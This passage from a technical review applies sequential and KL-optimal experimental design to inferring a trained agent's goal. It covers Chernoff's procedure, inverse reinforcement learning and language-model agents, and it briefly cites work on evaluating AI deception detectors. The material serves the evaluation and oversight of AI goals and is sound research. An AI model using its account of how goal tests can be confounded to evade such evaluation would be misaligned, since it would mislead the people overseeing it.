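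Calculating d exactly is a difficult optimization problem, and a search would have to solve it for every candidate design. Harman and Müller therefore replace each model's mean with a linear approximation at its nominal parameter values, and restrict the parameters to intervals around those values, called nominal confidence sets. Finding the distance is then a least-squares problem with bounds, which a computer solves very quickly. Widening the intervals never increases the distance, and beyond a certain width it has no further effect. In an example that compares θx with exp(θx), using six observations between x = 1 and x = 2, the distance stopped changing once the intervals reached about 68% of their initial width.

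The criterion is fast to compute and symmetric, but less general. It assumes normal errors with the same variance in both models, so it does not account for the extra evidence that a rare action can provide. The linear approximation may be poor far from the nominal values. The experimenter still has to choose those values, now for both models, along with the widths of the intervals.

With softmax goals, the distance depends on the intervals allowed for β. If β can be zero under both goals, both can predict completely random actions, and the distance is zero for every design. If β instead lies between 0.5 and 1.5 under both, the probability of action 1 in C is at least 0.62 under Goal 1 and at most 0.38 under Goal 2. When both goals have β = 0.5, the gap in C is larger than in A or B, so no design can do better than putting every run in C. The linear approximation leads to the same conclusion.

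A lower limit on β also helps with the KL-criterion. If Goal 1 is true with β = 1, A is as informative as C when the rival's β is 0.354, and less informative when the rival's β is higher. If values below 0.354 can be ruled out, the best design therefore puts every run in C. By symmetry, the same holds if Goal 2 is true. With a lower limit of 0.5, C yields 0.257 nats per run, so 18 runs are enough for an expected log-likelihood ratio of ln 100, whichever goal the agent has. If we know reliably how consistently the agent acts, we may not need to choose a goal in advance.

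### Choosing each test from the results so far

A sequential design needs no prior probabilities and no permanent choice between the hypotheses. The experimenter starts with a few runs of each test and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit both hypotheses to all the data. The one with the higher likelihood is the favorite.
2. Treat the fitted favorite as true, and calculate the KL divergence from it to the fitted rival in every test.
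3. Run the test with the largest divergence, and add the result to the data.

The experiment ends when the likelihood ratio reaches a target or the budget runs out. For normal errors with constant variance, step 2 reduces to finding the largest squared gap between the fitted means, which is Hunter and Reiner's rule. Yousefi (2021), in *A comparison of sequential design procedures for discriminating enzyme kinetic models*, notes that this rule leads to a T-optimal design in the long run. After n runs, the next one moves a share of 1/(n + 1) of the design's weight to the test that the rival fits worst. The first-order algorithm makes the same kind of move, but with nominal values instead of estimates.

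Suppose an agent has taken action 1 in four of five runs of A, four of five runs of B and three of five runs of C. Goal 1 fits best with β = 0.76 and Goal 2 with β = 0.58. The data are about twice as probable under Goal 1, so Goal 1 becomes the favorite. The divergence from Goal 1 to Goal 2 is 0.08 nats in A, 0.02 in B and 0.21 in C, so the experimenter runs C next. If the agent keeps preferring action 1 there, Goal 2's fitted β falls. That makes A more informative, and eventually the experimenter divides the runs between A and C, as in the one-sided design for Goal 1. If the evidence came to favor Goal 2, the experimenter would shift runs from A to B.

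### Chernoff's argument for efficiency

The best-known argument for such procedures comes from Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959). It opens by describing a scientist whose first experiments are tentative and whose ideas become more definite as data accumulate. Chernoff assumes a finite number of tests and possible states. A state determines the probability of every result in every test, so a goal together with one value of β is a state. Each hypothesis covers some of the states.

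*On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) summarizes the procedure. After each run, the experimenter makes the most probable state the favorite and picks the next test at random, with probabilities that depend on the favorite. The experiment stops when some hypothesis has a probability above 1 − δ. When the two hypotheses cover several states each, the right probabilities are the shares of the KL-optimal design for a finite list of rivals, where the rivals are the states of the other hypothesis. The experimenter can calculate these shares in advance. Let D be this design's score for the true state. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) calls D Chernoff's information number.

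One half of Chernoff's argument shows that, when δ is small, any procedure with errors as rare as δ needs at least about ln(1/δ)/D runs on average. The log-likelihood ratio has to reach about ln(1/δ) against every state of the other hypothesis. However the experimenter divides the runs among the tests, the evidence against at least one of those states grows by no more than D per run on average.

The other half shows that Chernoff's procedure comes close to this limit. A wrong state may look most likely at first, but the probability of this falls exponentially as the runs accumulate, so the average number of runs that use a wrong state's design stays bounded, however small δ is. Nearly all the other runs use the right design and yield D nats each. As δ shrinks, ln(1/δ)/D grows without bound, so the runs that used a wrong state's design become a negligible part of the total.

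In the A/B/C example, D is 0.2085 under either goal if β = 1. With δ = 0.01, the limit is about 22 runs whichever goal is true, compared with about 30 for the balanced design. But the argument does not show how many runs early mistakes add, and in an experiment this small they could use up the eight runs saved. The argument also applies only to a finite list of states, whereas β can take any value in a range. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's results to infinitely many states.

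This doesn't contradict the earlier result that adaptive choice can't improve the long-run error rate for two fixed hypotheses, because that result fixes the number of runs in advance. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Naghshvar and Javidi with distinguishing the gain from stopping once the evidence suffices and the gain from choosing tests adaptively. Tests Y and Z show both. An experimenter who repeats Y and stops at a target likelihood ratio gets 1.61 nats per run if hypothesis 1 is true and 0.64 if hypothesis 2 is. Using Y when the evidence favors hypothesis 1 and Z when it favors hypothesis 2 gives 1.61 nats per run in the long run, whichever hypothesis is true.

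### When the favorite is wrong

Early results can make the wrong goal the favorite, which leads to worse tests and delays the correction. If Goal 1 is true but Goal 2 is the favorite, the experimenter runs B and C and gains only 0.098 nats of evidence for Goal 1 per run, less than half of what A and C would yield. A wrong goal can't stay the favorite forever under Chernoff's procedure, because the design it chooses for a favorite always separates that goal from every state of the other hypothesis.

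The experimenter can, however, keep assuming the wrong version of the right goal. Suppose Goal 2 gives action 1 a probability of 0.5 in tests M and N. A cautious version of Goal 1 gives it 0.7 in M and 0.6 in N, while a bold version gives it 0.7 in M and 0.95 in N. The agent follows the bold version, but misleading early results make the cautious one look more likely. Under the cautious version, M yields 0.082 nats per run and N only 0.020, so the experimenter runs only M. Both versions predict the same behavior in M, so its results can't reveal the mistake. The experimenter still identifies the right goal, but needs about 56 runs to reach an expected log-likelihood ratio of ln 100. Ten runs of N would have been enough, because N yields 0.495 nats per run when the bold version is true.

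Chernoff ruled out such cases by assuming that every test separates every pair of states. Goals with a free β break this assumption. In A, for example, Goal 1 with β = 1 and Goal 2 with β = 2 predict the same probabilities. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) points out that a weaker assumption is enough when every state counts as a separate hypothesis. The design for the favorite state then has to separate that state from all the others, including those with the same goal but a different β. This protects against getting stuck, but it uses runs on distinctions that don't matter for telling the two goals apart.

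The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the experimenter sometimes runs a test regardless of which hypothesis currently leads. It is most useful early on. Ten runs of N at the start would yield an average of 3.3 nats in favor of the bold version over the cautious one, enough to correct most misleading starts. Exploration can then become rarer, and if its share of the runs tends to zero, the long-run efficiency is unchanged. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, compared Chernoff's approach with one by Box and Hill and found that some minor changes to Chernoff's procedures improved the results.

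### Sequential procedures in practice

Yousefi's simulations indicate roughly how long the learning takes. They compare two models of how an inhibitor slows an enzyme reaction, competitive and noncompetitive inhibition, over 500 observations. Besides the T-rule, Yousefi tried sequential versions of Ds-optimality and of Harman and Müller's criterion. Neither inhibition model contains the other, so the Ds-rule uses a larger model with an extra parameter λ, which is 1 for competitive and 0 for noncompetitive. The table shows how many observations each rule needed before its criterion value per observation reached 75% and 95% of the maximum.

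| Rule | Competitive true, 75% | Competitive true, 95% | Noncompetitive true, 75% | Noncompetitive true, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 16 | 105 | 16 | 97 |
| Ds | 28 | 61 | 16 | 74 |
| Harman and Müller | 26 | 87 | 60 | 138 |

All three rules come close to their optimum within 60 observations, but the last few percentage points take much longer. Each rule has a different criterion, so the percentages measure how quickly it approaches its own optimum, not how often it identifies the true model. The counts seem to come from one simulated experiment per true model, so some differences between rules may be due to chance.

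For yes-or-no responses, Müller and Ponce de Leon (1993), in *Discrimination Between Two Binary Data Models*, proposed two sequential methods that work whether or not one model contains the other, and compared them with locally optimal designs in simulations. The comparison is demanding for the sequential methods when the assumed model and its nominal values are correct, because the locally optimal design then starts with information that a sequential method must get from the data.

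May and Tommasi (2011), in *Model selection and parameter estimation in non-linear nested models*, consider a series of models in which each contains the one before. Their procedure works in batches. The first batch uses a design for both discrimination and estimation, based on nominal parameter values. The analyst then starts with the largest model and uses likelihood ratio tests to compare each model with the next smaller one, stopping when a test first rejects the smaller model. The estimates from the latest batch replace the nominal values in the next design.

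The balance between discrimination and estimation also changes. The weight on estimating a model's parameters is the square of the proportion of batches in which the analyst has selected that model, and the remaining weight goes to discrimination. Suppose there are two models and the analyst has selected the larger one in three batches out of four. The weights are then 9/16 for estimating the larger model, 1/16 for estimating the smaller one, and 6/16 for discrimination. If the analyst has selected the larger model in nine batches out of ten, the weight on discrimination is 0.18.

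May and Tommasi support the procedure with two theorems and no simulations. Under their conditions, which require the batches to grow without limit, the probability of selecting the true model approaches one, and the design approaches the one that best estimates that model's parameters. The proof of the first theorem needs only the evidence from the first batch, whose design still depends on nominal values, so the theorem doesn't show that adapting the tests speeds up the choice of model. May and Tommasi also cite a simulation study by Dette and Kwiecien in which non-sequential designs did better than an earlier sequential method for nested linear models. They leave the extension to models that don't contain each other, such as the coin and right-end hypotheses, for future work.

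Recent work mostly refines Chernoff's procedure. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares the leading hypothesis with only one challenger at each step. Once the procedure has identified the right pair, its tests converge to Chernoff's design. This resembles comparing the favorite with the refitted rival, since both methods consider one opponent at a time.

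Two of the 2025 papers, *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* and *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, consider tests with different costs. They keep Chernoff's procedure but replace each favorite's design with the one that yields the most evidence per unit of expected cost. Suppose Goal 1 is the favorite with β = 1, and a run of C costs three times as much as a run of A or B. The best split of runs then moves from 52% in A and 48% in C to about 66% in A and 34% in C. The evidence per run falls from 0.2085 to 0.193 nats, but the evidence per unit of cost, taking one run of A as the unit, rises from 0.106 to 0.115 nats.

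## From single actions to episodes of a trained agent

A trained agent usually takes many actions in a run, and each can provide evidence about its goal. An experimenter who records only the first action, or only whether the agent got the coin, loses most of that evidence. The experimenter can instead treat the whole episode, the full sequence of situations and actions, as a single response. Aletti and colleagues point out that the KL-criterion works with any distribution of responses, so the experimenter only needs the divergence between the two hypotheses' distributions over episodes.

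### The chain rule

An episode starts in a state s₀, where the agent takes action a₀ and moves to state s₁, and so on. The state includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Goal hypothesis i gives the agent's action probabilities, πᵢ(a|s). The environment determines the probability ρ(s₀) of the starting state and the probability m(s′|s,a) that action a leads from s to s′. The probability of an episode is then

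Pᵢ(episode) = ρ(s₀) Π_t πᵢ(a_t|s_t) m(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

The environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent wants, so ρ and m are the same under both hypotheses. They cancel in the log-likelihood ratio:

ln(P₁/P₂) = Σ_t ln[π₁(a_t|s_t)/π₂(a_t|s_t)].

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation when it compares reward functions by how well each explains a demonstration.

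If hypothesis 1 is true, the average of each term, given the state, is the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities in that state. Adding up the terms over an average episode gives the chain rule:

KL(P₁,P₂) = Σ_s N₁(s) KL(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s)),

where N₁(s) is the average number of times per episode that an agent with the assumed-true goal acts in state s. In a design for single actions, the experimenter decides how many observations each test gets. Within an episode, the agent's own behavior decides how often each state occurs, and the experimenter can influence this only through the layout and the starting point. N₁(s) depends on m, so the experimenter needs to know or simulate the environment to choose a design, but not to analyze the results.

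Suppose an agent comes to a fork where one branch is a corridor. It enters the corridor with probability 0.9 under Goal 1 and 0.1 under Goal 2. The fork yields 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76 nats, whichever goal is true. Inside the corridor the agent makes a second choice, going one way with probability 0.824 under Goal 1 and 0.176 under Goal 2. That choice yields 1.0 nat, again whichever goal is true.

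| True goal | Fork | Chance of reaching the second choice | Second choice adds | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1.76 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.66 |
| Goal 2 | 1.76 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.86 |

Each choice alone separates the two goals equally well whichever one is assumed true, but the whole episode separates them better when Goal 1 is assumed true, because an agent with Goal 2 rarely reaches the second choice. Moving that choice to the other branch would swap the two totals. An experimenter who adds an informative choice to a level should therefore put it where an agent with the assumed-true goal is likely to reach it.

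The experimenter handles free parameters as before. N₁(s) doesn't depend on the rival's parameters, so the experimenter computes it once and then finds the β that minimizes the average divergence over all the episodes in the design. A single level can now replace a design with several tests. Suppose an agent faces the choice from the earlier test A and then, whatever it did, the choice from test C. Alone, A scored zero and C scored 0.111 nats, but an episode with both scores 0.416 nats, because the same β must apply to both choices under the rival hypothesis.

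Zero probabilities are a bigger problem in long episodes, because a rival hypothesis that gives zero probability to even one action gives zero probability to the whole episode. *A robust optimization approach to experimental design for model discrimination* (2011), which applies KL-optimality to systems that change over time, defines the criterion for models that agree on which events are impossible. For an agent, both hypotheses must therefore allow some chance of a mistake at every step.

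Whether to observe whole episodes also depends on the effort involved. Bajgar and colleagues compared full demonstrations, which averaged 8.8 steps, with single actions in chosen states. One demonstration was more informative than one action, but for the same total number of steps, single actions did better because each could come from the most informative state. Single actions are therefore worth considering when it is easy to place the agent in any state, while letting the agent continue makes sense when most of the effort goes into setting up a run.

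### Memory within and between runs

The chain rule allows each action to change the agent's next state, but it assumes that the action probabilities depend only on the current state. An agent with memory may also react to earlier events, for example by avoiding a path it has already tried. The chain rule still holds if s_t stands for the whole history up to step t, but each hypothesis must then specify action probabilities for every history, which is much harder.

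Arghal and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by showing their language model the complete grid at every step. They list memory, how the agent updates its beliefs, and how it balances exploring against heading for the goal as factors that would otherwise confound the results. When language models could see only part of the grid, they performed poorly and often retraced their steps. An analyst who treated each repeated step as new evidence about the goal would become far too confident.

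To combine several runs, the analyst multiplies their likelihoods, as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) does for demonstrations from different environments. This is correct only if the runs are independent given the reward function and the environment. An agent that remembers its previous run, or a language model whose context still contains it, may repeat what it did before, so the runs would not be independent.

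Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.7 under Goal 1 and 0.3 under Goal 2. One run yields 0.339 nats on average, so ten independent runs yield 3.39. If the agent instead copies its first choice in the other nine runs, all ten yield only 0.339 nats. If that first choice is left, an analyst who doesn't know about the copying will calculate odds of about 4,800 to 1 for Goal 1, when the correct odds are 7 to 3. If Goal 1 is true, there is a 30% chance that the agent goes right all ten times, and the same analyst will then report odds of about 4,800 to 1 for Goal 2. Running the same level repeatedly with the same random seed has a similar effect, because every run after the first is a copy.

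The simplest remedy is to reset the agent and use a new random seed before each run. An experimenter who can't reset the agent can treat the whole series of runs as one long episode if the hypotheses describe how the agent learns from earlier runs. If they don't, it's safer to count the series as one observation. The order of the tests then matters too, and randomizing it for each series at least prevents the same test from always coming first.

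### How reward inference chooses environments

No published study appears to have applied T- or KL-optimality by name to the goals of a trained agent. In the experiments on trained agents described earlier, the researchers designed the revealing scenarios themselves or generated them at random. The methods most similar to KL-optimal design come from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from observed behavior. Some of its methods choose the environments in which to observe the agent, but they optimize other quantities.

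After each experiment, Amin and Singh choose the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the set of reward functions not yet ruled out, whatever the agent does. If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. The agent then chooses between getting one of the other states for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. By changing the odds of the gamble, the experimenter narrows down that state's value, as in a binary search, and does the same for each remaining state.

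Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter saw the agent's chosen action in every square, which is more than a single run would show. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the estimated reward of any square averaged 0.27 with their method and 0.97 with the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and settings.

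This method depends on an agent that never makes mistakes, because otherwise the volume never shrinks. Even with such an agent, the method can never rule out the reward function that gives every state the same reward, because any behavior is optimal under it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. They start with probabilities for the possible reward functions. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest average regret under those probabilities. They then choose the environment where that policy's average regret is highest. The demonstrator therefore acts where uncertainty about the reward function would make an agent lose the most reward.

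In a maze with three goal squares and patches of lava, this method located all three goals after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all three, and some had no route to any goal. The results were less clear in four simulated control tasks. The next table shows how well a policy trained on the inferred reward did in new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is the demonstrator's performance.

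| How the environments were chosen | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| At random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Choosing environments by regret beat using a single environment in all four tasks, but it beat choosing them at random in only two. The standard errors range from 2 to 13 points, so the small differences in Hopper and HalfCheetah could easily be due to chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from using several environments, however they are chosen.

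Bajgar and colleagues choose the environment with the largest expected information gain, which is how much one more demonstration would reduce uncertainty about the reward on average. To estimate it, they draw reward functions from the current probabilities and simulate demonstrations for each. They then measure how much better the reward function that produced a demonstration predicts it, compared with the average prediction across all the reward functions. In one experiment, they used the method to choose starting squares in a 6 by 6 grid, to learn how much an agent disliked water, mud and lava. In another, every square of a 7 by 7 grid had its own random reward. In both, the method reduced uncertainty more than the alternatives did, and a policy based on its results earned more reward.

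One of those alternatives, which Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, selects the demonstration in which the agent's actions are hardest to predict. In the first grid it always chose the same square, a "jail" that the agent could never leave. All actions are equally good there, so the agent acts at random whatever its reward function is. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that actions may be unpredictable because the agent is indifferent between them, not because the experimenter lacks knowledge of the reward, in which case observing more of them teaches the experimenter nothing. The KL-criterion avoids this problem because the divergence is zero in any state where both hypotheses predict the same random behavior.

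Further evidence adds little expected information gain once one goal is already likely, but it still counts in full toward the KL-criterion. With two equally likely goals, expected information gain can never exceed the initial uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The fork in the earlier example has an information gain of 0.37 nats, and the second choice in the corridor adds only 0.04, because Goal 1 is already 90% likely by the time the agent has entered the corridor. The KL-criterion for the second choice is 0.90 nats if Goal 1 is true, since it measures how fast the likelihood ratio grows, regardless of how much doubt is left. Information gain is a natural way to choose the next run, while the KL-criterion suits dividing up a large number of runs in advance.

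Tests A, B and C show how the methods differ on the same problem. The two goals favor different actions only in C. The values in the table assume that the two goals are equally likely, and the information gain is calculated with β = 1.

| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the two goals ruled out, if the agent never errs | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Lowest average regret | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.111 |
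| KL-optimal share, Goal 1 true and Goal 2's β free | 52% | 0% | 48% |

The first three methods would choose C every time. The KL-criterion gives half of the runs to A because those runs show how consistently the agent acts. Regret gives them no value because the same action is best under both goals. Information gain could give them value if the experimenter also treated β as unknown, but learning β would then count as progress even when it didn't help to separate the goals.

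In all three studies, the researchers wrote the reward function themselves and could check the answer against it. That is a sensible way to test a method, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent whose training produced a goal nobody specified. We also don't know whether a KL-optimal design would identify such a goal in fewer runs than scenarios that a thoughtful researcher chose.

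### When neither goal is right

A trained agent may have a goal that neither hypothesis describes. The likelihood ratio will still favor one of them. If the agent's actual action probabilities in a test are p*, the average evidence for Goal 1 over Goal 2 in each run is

KL(p*, P₂) − KL(p*, P₁).

The evidence therefore favors whichever hypothesis is closer to the agent's behavior in the chosen tests, and the other hypothesis may be closer in a different test. In the following example, neither hypothesis has free parameters.

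| Test | P(action 1), Goal 1 | P(action 1), Goal 2 | P(action 1), actual agent | Average evidence per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.34 nats for Goal 1 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 nats for Goal 2 |

The choice of tests alone determines which goal the evidence favors. After 20 runs of R, the average log-likelihood ratio corresponds to odds of about 850 to 1 for Goal 1, and after 20 runs of S, to the same odds for Goal 2. If the runs are split equally between R and S, the evidence cancels out on average.

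The KL-criterion gives no protection here. If the experimenter assumes that Goal 1 is true, R scores 0.79 nats and S scores 1.03, so all the runs go to S, where the results favor Goal 2. If the experimenter assumes Goal 2, all the runs go to R, where the results favor Goal 1. Either way, the experimenter rejects the assumed goal with great confidence.

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in a set of mazes where two equally short paths led to the goal square and a useless key lay on one of them. An agent that wanted only to reach the goal square should take each path about half the time. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Suppose that a rival hypothesis, "collect keys", predicts 95%. Each run then yields an average of 0.32 nats in favor of "reach the goal square", so 100 runs yield about 32 nats, or odds of nearly 10¹⁴ to 1. Yet if an agent chose evenly between the paths,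 fewer than one in a thousand sets of 100 independent runs would show it taking the key's path at least that often. "Reach the goal square" fits the model's behavior much better than its rival does, but it doesn't explain why the model favored the path with the key.

An experimenter can detect this with an absolute goodness-of-fit check, which compares the favored hypothesis with the data rather than with the other hypothesis. In 60 runs of test R, the agent in the table would take action 1 about 45 times, while Goal 1 predicts 54. If Goal 1 were true, the chance of 45 or fewer would be about 1 in 1,500, so the experimenter should reject it even though it fits the data better than Goal 2. With 20 runs, the typical result is 15 where Goal 1 predicts 18, and the chance of 15 or fewer is about 4%, which is only weak evidence against Goal 1. The likelihood ratio is already overwhelming after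 those 20 runs, so an experiment long enough to choose between two hypotheses may be too short to show that both are wrong.

If the hypotheses have free parameters, the analyst can fit the winning hypothesis to the data, simulate many experiments from it, and check whether the real data look unusual compared with the simulated data. When β is free, a wrong goal can go unnoticed, because lowering β makes almost any behavior look like noise. One warning sign is that the agent takes the same action in nearly every run of a test even though the best-fitting β implies erratic behavior.

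The design limits what such a check can find. If all the runs are in test C and β is free, Goal 1 can match any frequency of action 1 between a half and one exactly, so no result in that range can count against it. Tests A and C together give two frequencies to match with one parameter, which leaves one degree of freedom for detecting a misfit. Additional tests provide more. The experimenter can therefore set aside some runs for tests that the KL-optimal design doesn't use. *Robust Discrimination Designs* cites an earlier result that spreading observations evenly maximizes the worst-case power to detect an unspecified departure from a model.

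The same paper also allows for possible errors in the models. Each model's mean response may deviate from its formula by a limited amount, in whatever way makes the two models hardest to tell apart, and the design maximizes the divergence that remains. In an example with 20 observations and two response curves, the best design without deviations put every observation at x = 0.3. Allowing small deviations spread the observations over five points, and allowing larger ones spread them over ten. At one noise level, the power was 73% without deviations, 65% against the worst small deviations, and 54% against the worst larger ones.

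Many of these designs use slightly different tests instead of repeating the same one. For agents, this means using 50 corridors with slightly different layouts instead of running the agent 50 times in one corridor. If one layout has a feature that attracts the agent for reasons unrelated to either goal, that feature will affect only a few of the results.

### Action probabilities for language-model agents

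All of these calculations require the probability of each action under each goal. For the gridworld agents in the reward-inference studies, a computer can calculate every action's value and apply the softmax rule. It is much less clear how to obtain these probabilities for agents built on language models.

A language model assigns a probability to every word fragment it might output next, but Arghal and colleagues found that these probabilities don't give the action probabilities of a model that reasons before it acts. By the end of the reasoning, the action is in effect already settled, and its probability is close to 1. The randomness lies in the reasoning, which may reach a different conclusion on another run. They therefore estimated the action probabilities by running the model ten times on each grid and counting its actions. With only ten runs, the standard error of an estimated probability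 can be as high as 0.16, and an action that never occurs could still have a probability of 26%. The KL-criterion is most sensitive to these rare actions.

Counting also describes only what this agent does. To predict what an agent with a particular goal would do, the experimenter has to know what the agent believes about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and more than one is often optimal. The reconstruction was also imprecise, and the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall. Still, the result suggests that some of the mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid. An experimenter who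 assumed the agent's beliefs were accurate would treat all the mistakes as noise or as evidence for another goal.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this as a problem with three parts: what an agent wants, what it believes and what it does. Two of them are often enough to predict the third. Biologists can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same actions.

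Smith and colleagues add that a language model's beliefs change easily with the text it is given, and that the model may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. This is a particular problem for experimental design because the experimenter deliberately changes the situation between tests. The KL-criterion assumes that a hypothesis has the same parameters in every test. If rewording a scenario changes what the model believes or which role it adopts, the experimenter may in effect be observing a different agent in each test. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that act, for example as software agents, may be easier to study than models that only converse, because their actions can contradict what they say.

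Arghal and colleagues accept Amin and Singh's result that well-chosen experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, always acts optimally and applies the same goal in every new environment. They doubt that agents based on language models meet these conditions. A softmax hypothesis does not require optimal behavior, but it still assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs and the same goal in every test. Checking either assumption requires observing the agent in more situations than the optimal design would use.
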